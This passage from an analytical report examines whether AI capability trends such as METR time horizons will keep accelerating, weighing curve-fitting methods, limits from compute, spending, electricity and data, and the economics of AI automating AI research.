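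The second model is harder to refute because one of its two factors had not yet started to slow. It still implies a limit, since the reasoning factor can at most double after 6 June 2026. If base ability originally doubled about every seven months, it had about 16% left to gain, so the whole horizon could grow to at most about 2.3 times its June value. The working week that The Information reports for GPT-6 Astra would be 2.5 times the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, but those 16 hours are only a lower bound, so this version of the model has not clearly failed. If the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, this version will have failed by about the end of 2026.

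### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Testing curves on data they were not fitted to is a fairer comparison, because a curve with many parameters can match old points closely and still predict new ones badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits each curve to the early part of a series, measures its error in predicting the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats the process. It compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

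On the first three measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line fitted to the data since 2023. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. On WeirdML, one straight line for all models predicted best.

A straight line here means exponential growth in the time horizon, because Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon, and adding the same amount to a logarithm in each period multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Even the slowest of the eight curves, the single straight line, is therefore exponential. A line two to three times as steep is also exponential, but it shortens a doubling time of eight months to roughly three or four. The curve that Epoch's list calls "exponential" would mean that the horizon's growth rate itself grows exponentially.

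Ge et al. and Epoch agree that reasoning models caused the surge but disagree about what kind of surge it was. If reasoning had been a one-off boost, the newer models would form a higher line with the old slope, or one that was starting to flatten. Epoch found a steeper slope that had lasted about a year and a half by April 2026, which counts against an early fade. But none of the eight curves Epoch fitted is S-shaped, so it compared steady growth with accelerating growth and didn't test for a levelling-off. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch doesn't commit to a precise growth rate.

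WeirdML may not have shown the speed-up seen in the other three measures because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training them for. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work. Or the WeirdML data may be too limited to show a speed-up, since they include only about a year of models from before the change.

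A bend in METR's chart can also come from measuring ability by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that AI models have about as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between 2023 and late 2024. The effect doesn't seem to have distorted the overall chart much. When the paper plots each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon, rescaled to match, the points land almost exactly on METR's.

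### Bends that forecasters saw too early

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agrees that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but complains that people treat this as evidence of when growth will slow. He cites the solar forecasts in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, which were wrong year after year, and the United Nations' forecasts of birth rates. The UN repeatedly predicted that the decline was about to ease in countries where it then continued. South Korea's birth rate may finally have levelled off, long after the UN first predicted that its decline would ease.

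Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. But there is reason to expect errors in this direction. Sandberg and his co-authors simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as the outbreak went on. Until the true inflection point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. They think predictions of "peak oil" went wrong in a similar way, with the peak said to be imminent for decades while world production kept rising. Not all of those predictions came from fitting a curve. A fitted inflection in June 2025, from data that end in November 2025, closely matches this pattern.

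This doesn't show that AI progress won't slow soon. A method that puts the inflection point near the present regardless of its true date will also put it there when that is correct, so its output is weak evidence for or against a coming slowdown.

### The Lindy rule and the 22%

Alexander proposes using Lindy's law to predict how long a trend will last when we don't know why it exists. Under this law, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted, because someone who comes across a trend at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived right at its end. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, seven years before he wrote, so he expects it to last roughly another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

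This number comes from assuming that trend lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The chance that a trend of age t lasts at least another s years is then (t / (t + s))^a, where a larger exponent a makes long lifetimes rarer. Alexander's figure corresponds to a = 1. A seven-year-old trend then has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years, and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

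With that exponent, seven years is the median remaining lifetime. The mean is infinite, because rare, very long-lasting trends raise it without limit. If "on average" refers to the mean, the exponent has to be 2. The trend then has a (7/9)², or 60%, chance of surviving two more years and a 40% chance of ending within them. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

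The start date matters even more. As he states it, the rule counts from the last time the trend changed, which Epoch dates to 2024. The table shows the chance of a change within two years for three start dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance if a = 1 | Chance if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| "Scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
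| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

The answer ranges from 18% to 75%, depending on two choices that nobody can really defend. The rule also can't be used to predict which way a trend will change. Someone who applied it to the five-year-old trend in early 2024 would have been surprised when the trend sped up by the end of that year. The rule is useful for putting the burden of proof on anyone who is sure of either a plateau next year or another ten years of doubling. "It can't go on forever" is not a reason to be sure of a plateau next year.

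### When one S-curve follows another

Alexander also gives the best counterexample to his own position. The airspeed record climbed for decades, through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets and beyond. Each generation improved quickly, approached its limit and gave way to the next. Then progress stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no new generation followed, and that record still stands. Someone applying the Lindy rule on the day it was set would have predicted decades more progress.

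Successive S-curves can add up to an exponential. If each new AI technique multiplied the time horizon by ten over two years and then brought no further gains, five techniques in a row would multiply it by 100,000 in ten years. Apart from some wobbles, this would look like a doubling every 7.2 months, close to METR's long-run rate, even though no single technique grew exponentially for long. If the third technique arrived two years late, the horizon would stay flat for those two years and grow only 10,000-fold over the ten years. Each technique also has to multiply what came before. If techniques added hours instead, each would have to add about ten times as many as the one before to keep up the same growth.

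Ge and colleagues model progress without new breakthroughs by multiplying a fixed number of evenly spaced S-curves, all of them growing from the start. They prove that the product at first grows exponentially, then flattens after the last inflection. When quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates add up (roughly, for small rates), so the product initially grows at the combined rate of all the curves. As each curve nears its ceiling, it stops contributing to that growth. On this view, extending METR's straight line means assuming that breakthroughs will keep coming. Ge and colleagues note that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade and that nobody can guarantee the next one.

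How far to trust the trend depends partly on how one counts the advances behind it. Ge and colleagues count two S-curves, base models and reasoning, and two are far too few to estimate how often new ones arrive. They concede that one could split these further, into better data, larger models, new network designs and new ways of training. The trend deserves more trust if progress is the sum of dozens of small improvements, because a shortage of one kind would barely affect the total. But if progress depends on a couple of large ones, it could stall for years with little warning in the curve.

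Successive manufacturing innovations cut the price of nails by more than 90%, until the innovations ended around the middle of the 20th century and the price stopped falling. Fitting a curve to the earlier prices would not have predicted when. Alexander thinks better information did exist for the airspeed record. An engineer could have worked out roughly where ramjets reach their limit, and an economist could have guessed that no country would pay for whatever came after them.

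## How long computing power, money and energy can keep multiplying

How long AI's computing power can keep multiplying is partly an engineering question, about how much the industry can build and supply with electricity, and partly an economic one, about who will pay for it.

### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

A language model learns by predicting text, and its error measures how far off the predictions are. More training compute lowers this error in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. Leaving aside the error no model could avoid, because people don't write predictably, the simplest version is

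error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute, a is a constant and b is a small positive number. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%. Cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase, to 100 times the original compute, and halving it takes about a million times the original.

Time horizons respond more strongly to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Each family's developers used much the same algorithms for every size. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, the horizon rose in proportion to compute to the power of 0.454, so ten times the compute went with a horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon took 4.6 times the compute. The fit was good, but the trend flattened slightly for the largest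 models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

Better algorithms work like extra compute, so a method that reaches the same result with a third of the calculation in effect triples a developer's compute. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. With the exponent of 0.454, the horizon then grows 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.3 times implied by METR's original doubling time of seven months.

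Based on these figures, AI companies achieved the long exponential rise of the time horizon by increasing their inputs exponentially. The scaling law describes what they get for the money they spend, but it doesn't imply that they must keep spending.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The table lists recent estimates, where 5× means a fivefold increase each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) provides the growth rates for training compute, training costs, chip sales and chip performance. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* provides the figures for the two companies' spending and the largest data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides those for OpenAI's computing power and the cloud companies' spending. The efficiency estimate is from Whitfill and colleagues.

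| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4× |
| Spending on compute at Anthropic | 4× |
| Spending on compute at OpenAI | 3× |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5× |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5× |
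| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5× |

Most of these numbers are consistent with each other. The cost of a top training run grows 3.5× a year and the computing power each dollar buys grows 1.49×, which together give 5.2×, close to the 5× growth in training compute. Cloud companies' spending grows 1.7×, and multiplying that by the same 1.49× gives 2.5×, the growth in chips sold. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a lower figure of 3.55× for the hardware behind a top training run. That hardware went from about 24,000 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to over 400,000 much faster ones at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. But training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4× a year according to Epoch AI, and 3.55 × 1.4 is almost exactly 5.

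The largest training runs can't keep growing 5× while the supply of new chips grows 2.5×. They have outpaced the supply because developers ran them for longer, took a bigger share of the world's chips, and could give training a bigger share of their own. Neither share can exceed 100%, and a model that takes years to train is out of date before it's finished.

Some of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, so the 5× partly describes earlier growth. The efficiency figure is far less certain. Whitfill and colleagues calculated it as the growth in the horizon that compute didn't explain, and their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2× to 37× a year. Growth in chip sales may also have slowed below 2.5×, but Epoch AI considers the evidence statistically insignificant and says any slowdown could be only temporary, before Nvidia's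 next generation of chips.

### The bill for 2030

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). If spending kept growing 77% a year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. When Sam Altman tried to raise about $7 trillion in total for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

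Epoch AI estimates that all AI capital spending in 2026 will approach $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output, which implies world output of a little over $100 trillion. The $7.1 trillion would be close to 7% of that, or between 5% and 6% if the world economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

Revenue would have to grow even faster than output. From 2026 to 2030, the four companies would spend $15.4 trillion between them. If what they bought lasted five years, customers would have to pay about $3 trillion a year to cover it, before electricity and salaries. That is nearly 70 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026, which was about $45 billion. Anthropic is only one company, and its revenue grew tenfold in 2025, so a few more years like that would close the gap. But no company of its size had ever grown so fast, and another tenfold increase would be hard to sell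 once revenue reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings. They can do this for years if lenders believe in the returns, so financing sets no fixed end date for the build-out. But the build-out then depends on lenders' confidence, which can vanish quickly.

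Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The third report, published on 10 November 2026, states that "AI is not yet paying its way". *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found no economic impact of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Investors would answer that they are paying for sales in 2028, not 2026, which is fair, but the same answer could be given for investments that fail.

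AI would keep improving even if spending on it stopped growing. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall", because a company that spends the same amount every year still adds chips, and the new ones are better. It can also keep researching algorithms.

### What slower compute growth would do to progress

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much progress would slow. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points and multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The pace of progress is then proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute, which is now about 5 × 3, or 15-fold. Next, suppose that growth in compute falls from 5× to 1.4× a year, roughly what better chips would provide on a flat budget, while algorithms still improve 3× a year. The new pace as a share of the old one is

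ln(1.4 × 3) / ln(5 × 3) = 1.44 / 2.71 = 53%.

Growth in ECI slows from fifteen points a year to about eight, and the horizon's doubling time lengthens from four months to about seven and a half. The horizon still grows exponentially, but threefold a year instead of eightfold.

This version is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon eventually halves too. In the example, a fall from 5× to 1.4× cuts compute's growth rate to 21% of its former level (ln 1.4 / ln 5), and the growth rates of efficiency and the horizon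 eventually fall by the same proportion.

In a second version of the model, human researchers supply about two thirds of the input to algorithmic research, and their number keeps growing 1.6× a year, as OpenAI's staff has. The table shows the effect of the same slowdown in compute under each of the three assumptions.

| What drives algorithmic efficiency | Efficiency growth before and after | Pace of progress | ECI points a year | Doubling time |
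|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on compute | 3× and 3× | 53% | 8 | 7.5 months |
| Compute and a growing staff | 2.2× and 1.5× | 31% | 5 | 13 months |
| Compute alone | 3× and 1.3× | 21% | 3 | 19 months |

The same fall in compute growth can therefore slow AI progress to roughly the pace METR first measured, or to a pace where the horizon takes over a year and a half to double. None of the rows accounts for AI systems doing much of the research themselves, which could keep efficiency growing even with a fixed supply of chips.

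Whitfill and colleagues applied their compute-only model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than it would if compute kept growing at its old rate. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing fast. If the slight flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are much longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success comes seven years late rather than two.

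These dates already look too late. On the trend that leads to a one-month horizon in 2029, a one-week horizon, two doublings shorter, would come around the beginning of 2028. If GPT-6 Astra can do a working week's task, as The Information reported, it is over a year ahead of that trend. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress must depend less tightly on compute than the proportional model assumes, because horizons started growing much faster in 2024 and 2025 even though companies didn't increase their compute spending any faster than before. That speed-up could still be temporary, in which case the model would be wrong about a few years but roughly right about the long run.

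### Electricity

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examines what could stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concludes that a run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by then. The next table converts its estimates for each limit into multiples of GPT-4's training compute.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
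|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power across linked US data centres (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Unavoidable delays within the calculation | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 25 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. From there, the largest run would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power in early 2029 if growth were 5× a year, or in late 2029 if it were 4×.

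Electricity is the first limit on this list that training runs would reach. To estimate how much power a run of that size would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained using 27 megawatts. The 2030 run is 5,000 times as large, but better chips should cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by two, and longer training by three. That leaves 200 times the power of Llama 3.1, or about 6 gigawatts. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw close to 1 gigawatt.

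A developer can spread a training run over several sites, so it doesn't need all 6 gigawatts in one place. It can also pay for new gas or solar plants, which take three to five years to arrange and would cost much less than the chips they power. The industry has moved faster than the 2024 estimates assumed. Under those estimates, the best-supplied US company would have about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, but OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. However, OpenAI has an interest in sounding ambitious, and local resistance to data centres is growing. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

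Electricity supply therefore probably won't end the trend before 2030, but it would soon afterwards. Once training runs can't get any longer, the main remaining way to save power is to use more efficient chips, and chips' energy efficiency has improved by about 28% a year. If compute grew fivefold each year, power demand would then grow almost fourfold. Starting from 6 gigawatts in 2030, a single training run would need 23 gigawatts in 2031, over 90 in 2032 and about 360 in 2033. All US power stations combined produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

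### Chips and construction times

Chip shortages have already held back training. A 2025 article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, examined why nobody had trained a much larger successor to GPT-4. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run 50 times the size of GPT-4's would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 in total, so the run would have tied up roughly half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

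Since then, the largest developers have grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Some time around 2028 to 2030, then, they can no longer grow faster than the world's supply of chips. Keeping up 4× growth would then require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double each year, even with better chips. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to at least $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has started to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

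The limit on longer training runs should arrive sooner. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would get more for its money by starting later with newer ones. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach nine months around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then drop from 5× to about 3.6×. Under the assumptions in the first row of the slowdown table, progress would continue at 88% of its former pace. Developers could avoid this slowdown by using more chips at once, if they can get them.

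Bigger computing projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from September 2025, gives about half a year for buying tens of thousands of chips, one to two years for building a data centre and four to five for an advanced chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the first returns. Investors who want to see results before committing more would have to wait longer at each step, and no company would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute until about 2035, rather than 2030.

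So far, spending hasn't slowed. OpenAI's compute bill was growing about 2.2× a year when that essay appeared and has since grown 3× a year. Investors evidently didn't wait for the returns on one step before paying for the next. Builders can also beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But new chip factories have the longest delays on the list, and no developer has yet reached the scale at which it would need them, about $300 billion worth of compute.

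### Training data

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by half by 2030, and that images, audio and video could triple the supply. The table's range for data is wide because it is much less certain how much of this is good enough to train on and how many times a model can usefully train on the same data. At the low end, text would run short before the decade is over, and at the high end its supply wouldn't limit training for many years.

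The AI100 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, leans towards the low end. It thinks that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. According to Constantin, the panel expects future gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. This is weaker than the claim that progress is about to slow. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 takeaways, none of which gives a date for the data limit. According to the last one, the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five if the current pace continues.

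Developers have already partly overcome the data shortage. In mathematics and programming, a model can learn from its own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked automatically, so the amount of human writing matters less than it does in fields without such checks. This training uses a lot of compute, so it tightens the other limits.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Developers used it to create reasoning models, and it may be why horizons recently grew faster than compute and algorithms would predict. If so, part of that gain can't be repeated. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget. A developer can spend 50 times as much on it while increasing the total budget by only about half. Another fiftyfold increase would make the total budget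 about 17 times as large. Once reinforcement learning takes up much of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as total spending.

For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that the doubling time would return from about three and a half months to seven during 2026 or 2027. Horizons would keep the gains already made. Two years at the faster rate make them about ten times as long as two years at the slower rate would, which puts them about two years ahead. One reader replied that the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model of 2025. The 50% horizon had not slowed by November 2026, if the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is right, but the predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

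Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, but puts more weight on how models are used. He argues that enlarging the initial training on text has brought only modest gains since GPT-4 and that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. If he is right, much of the recent improvement has come from letting models think longer about each question. A developer pays for training once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. If each further gain requires ten times as much thinking, an answer soon costs more than it is worth.

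The main objection to Ord's argument is that developers can let a model reason at length, keep its correct answers, and train the next model to reach them quickly. They then pay for the long reasoning once instead of for every answer. It is also hard to tell from published results how much of a gain comes from longer thinking, because a new model usually differs from the old one in its initial training, later training and test conditions.

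The more cheaply chips can run AI reasoning, the later its cost will become a limit. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6×. Models could therefore reason for longer without costing more, but demand is absorbing the extra capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply, and the price of an hour on an AI chip had already risen by about 30% that year.

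## Whether AI that does AI research makes progress accelerate

AI systems already do part of the research into using computing power more efficiently. If they took over this research, slower growth in computing power would matter less. Better models would find the improvements that produce still better models, a feedback loop often called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

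Good's conclusion doesn't follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that even fully automated research can slow down, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Their starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for software efficiency, another name for algorithmic efficiency. Let R stand for research input, which includes both the researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments. In one common version of the model, the percentage growth rate of A is

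growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall speed. λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles A's growth rate. If λ is lower, extra research helps less, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 1, the same amount of research produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

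While people do all the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips, and A can grow at a steady rate only if R keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also support it.

If AI supplies the research, so that R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes θ × A^(λ−β). Whether it rises or falls depends on which of λ and β is larger. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, as in hyperbolic growth. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling and A grows only like a power of time, which is called polynomial growth.

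The table sets β to 1 and starts each case at a pace that would double A in six months.

| r | Growth rate after five doublings | Time for the first five doublings | Time for the next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.35 times the initial rate | 53 months | 149 months |
| 1 | unchanged | 30 months | 30 months |
| 1.3 | 2.8 times the initial rate | 19 months | 7 months |

In every row, AI does all the research and software never stops improving, but a thousandfold improvement takes almost 17 years when r is 0.7 and about two years when r is 1.3. With r at 1.3, the formula has no finite value after 29 months. Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, so a research loop on its own would almost never produce it. The exponential growth of the past decade came from people multiplying the inputs.

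A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will be better at improving some parts of a model's training than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI keeps reducing the amount one of them needs. Even if that amount fell to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before. Some software also has a limit on how much it can improve. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, neither humans nor AI can make it more than twice as fast.

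### Experiments that need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a million copies of a model can't run a million large experiments on a fixed number of chips. How much this limits AI's ability to speed up AI research depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product. If the amount of AI thinking rises in proportion to A but compute for experiments stays fixed, R rises only with the square root of A, so four times as much thinking only doubles R. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. With r at 1.3, which gave rapid acceleration in the table, the growth rate falls to 0.3 times its starting value after five doublings.

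If thinking can't replace experiments at all, R stops growing. With β at 1, each doubling of A then halves the growth rate, so after five doublings the rate is one thirty-second of its starting value.

Nobody knows which case is closest to reality. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one attempt to estimate how well researchers and experimental compute can replace each other was inconclusive. But experiments clearly use a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that in 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10% to final training runs.

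Better software eases the limit because a developer can repeat a small experiment with less compute, but this doesn't help much with testing whether a method works at the largest scale. Revenue also eases the limit, since a company whose models improve can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one inside research. The supply of chips and electricity limits the speed of the revenue loop.

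### How strong the loop is

Analysts can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. According to data collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold, and salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Research input, weighted by cost, therefore grew roughly threefold a year. The table shows what this implies for r under different published estimates of efficiency growth.

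| Estimated growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5× a year (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5× a year (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3× a year (initial training, an earlier estimate) | 1.0 |
| 3.5× a year (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10× a year (all stages, the newest estimate) | 2.1 |

The results are consistent with a loop that fades, grows exponentially or runs away. They are probably too high. No company has published how much computing power its AI researchers run on, and if that has grown more than threefold a year, research input has grown faster too, and r is lower.

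Even a high r isn't enough if better models don't speed up research very much. For its full condition, the paper multiplies r by the extra capability that a better algorithm brings and by the extra research that this capability makes possible. If the product exceeds 1, progress speeds up even with no growth in staff or chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability in ECI points and calculated that the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents came out, based on how much engineers say AI helps them, is 9% per point, which would double research productivity every eight points rather than every five. On these figures the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the researchers see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising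 and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

The threshold is as uncertain as r. If the true r is twice the value used to calculate the 15% threshold, the threshold is actually about 7%, and the loop has already passed it.

Naam is much more sceptical, calculating in the same month, September 2026, that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to reach the threshold. A return of 9% against a threshold of 15% is short by a factor of only 1.7. Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but thinks each step will face diminishing returns and that a runaway loop would take a major conceptual breakthrough. The two estimates differ at least threefold, so neither can be precise, but both put the loop below the threshold.

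*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the speed of AI progress doesn't by itself show whether the feedback from AI doing AI research is strong enough to compound. The paper uses a number, similar to the reproduction number for infections, that compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement than it took to make, and the effects compound from one generation of models to the next. AI development could pass 1 before anyone notices a speed-up. It could also move very fast while still below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

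### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Naam points out that on Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads over 90% of the tasks but completes none of them fully autonomously. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is a weak basis for projecting that far ahead, and the share must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 100%.

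Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and not their quality. In March, it asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview. The median answer was four times as much, though according to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower.

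Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure still implies a large effect on research. He writes that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of research. Suppose coding makes up one third of research, and research output is the product of its activities, each raised to the power of its share. Eight times the code then multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful when a model writes most of the code.

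### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on this question is METR's assessment of 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. They also examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and test results, including results for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

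The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On this index, Anthropic's models made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. The table gives METR's results as reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Bot Mutiny and Lorica, 2026).

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
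| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | about 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the noise within one analysis. The second row shows how much the result depends on the choice of analysis. At 1.1, almost nothing has changed.

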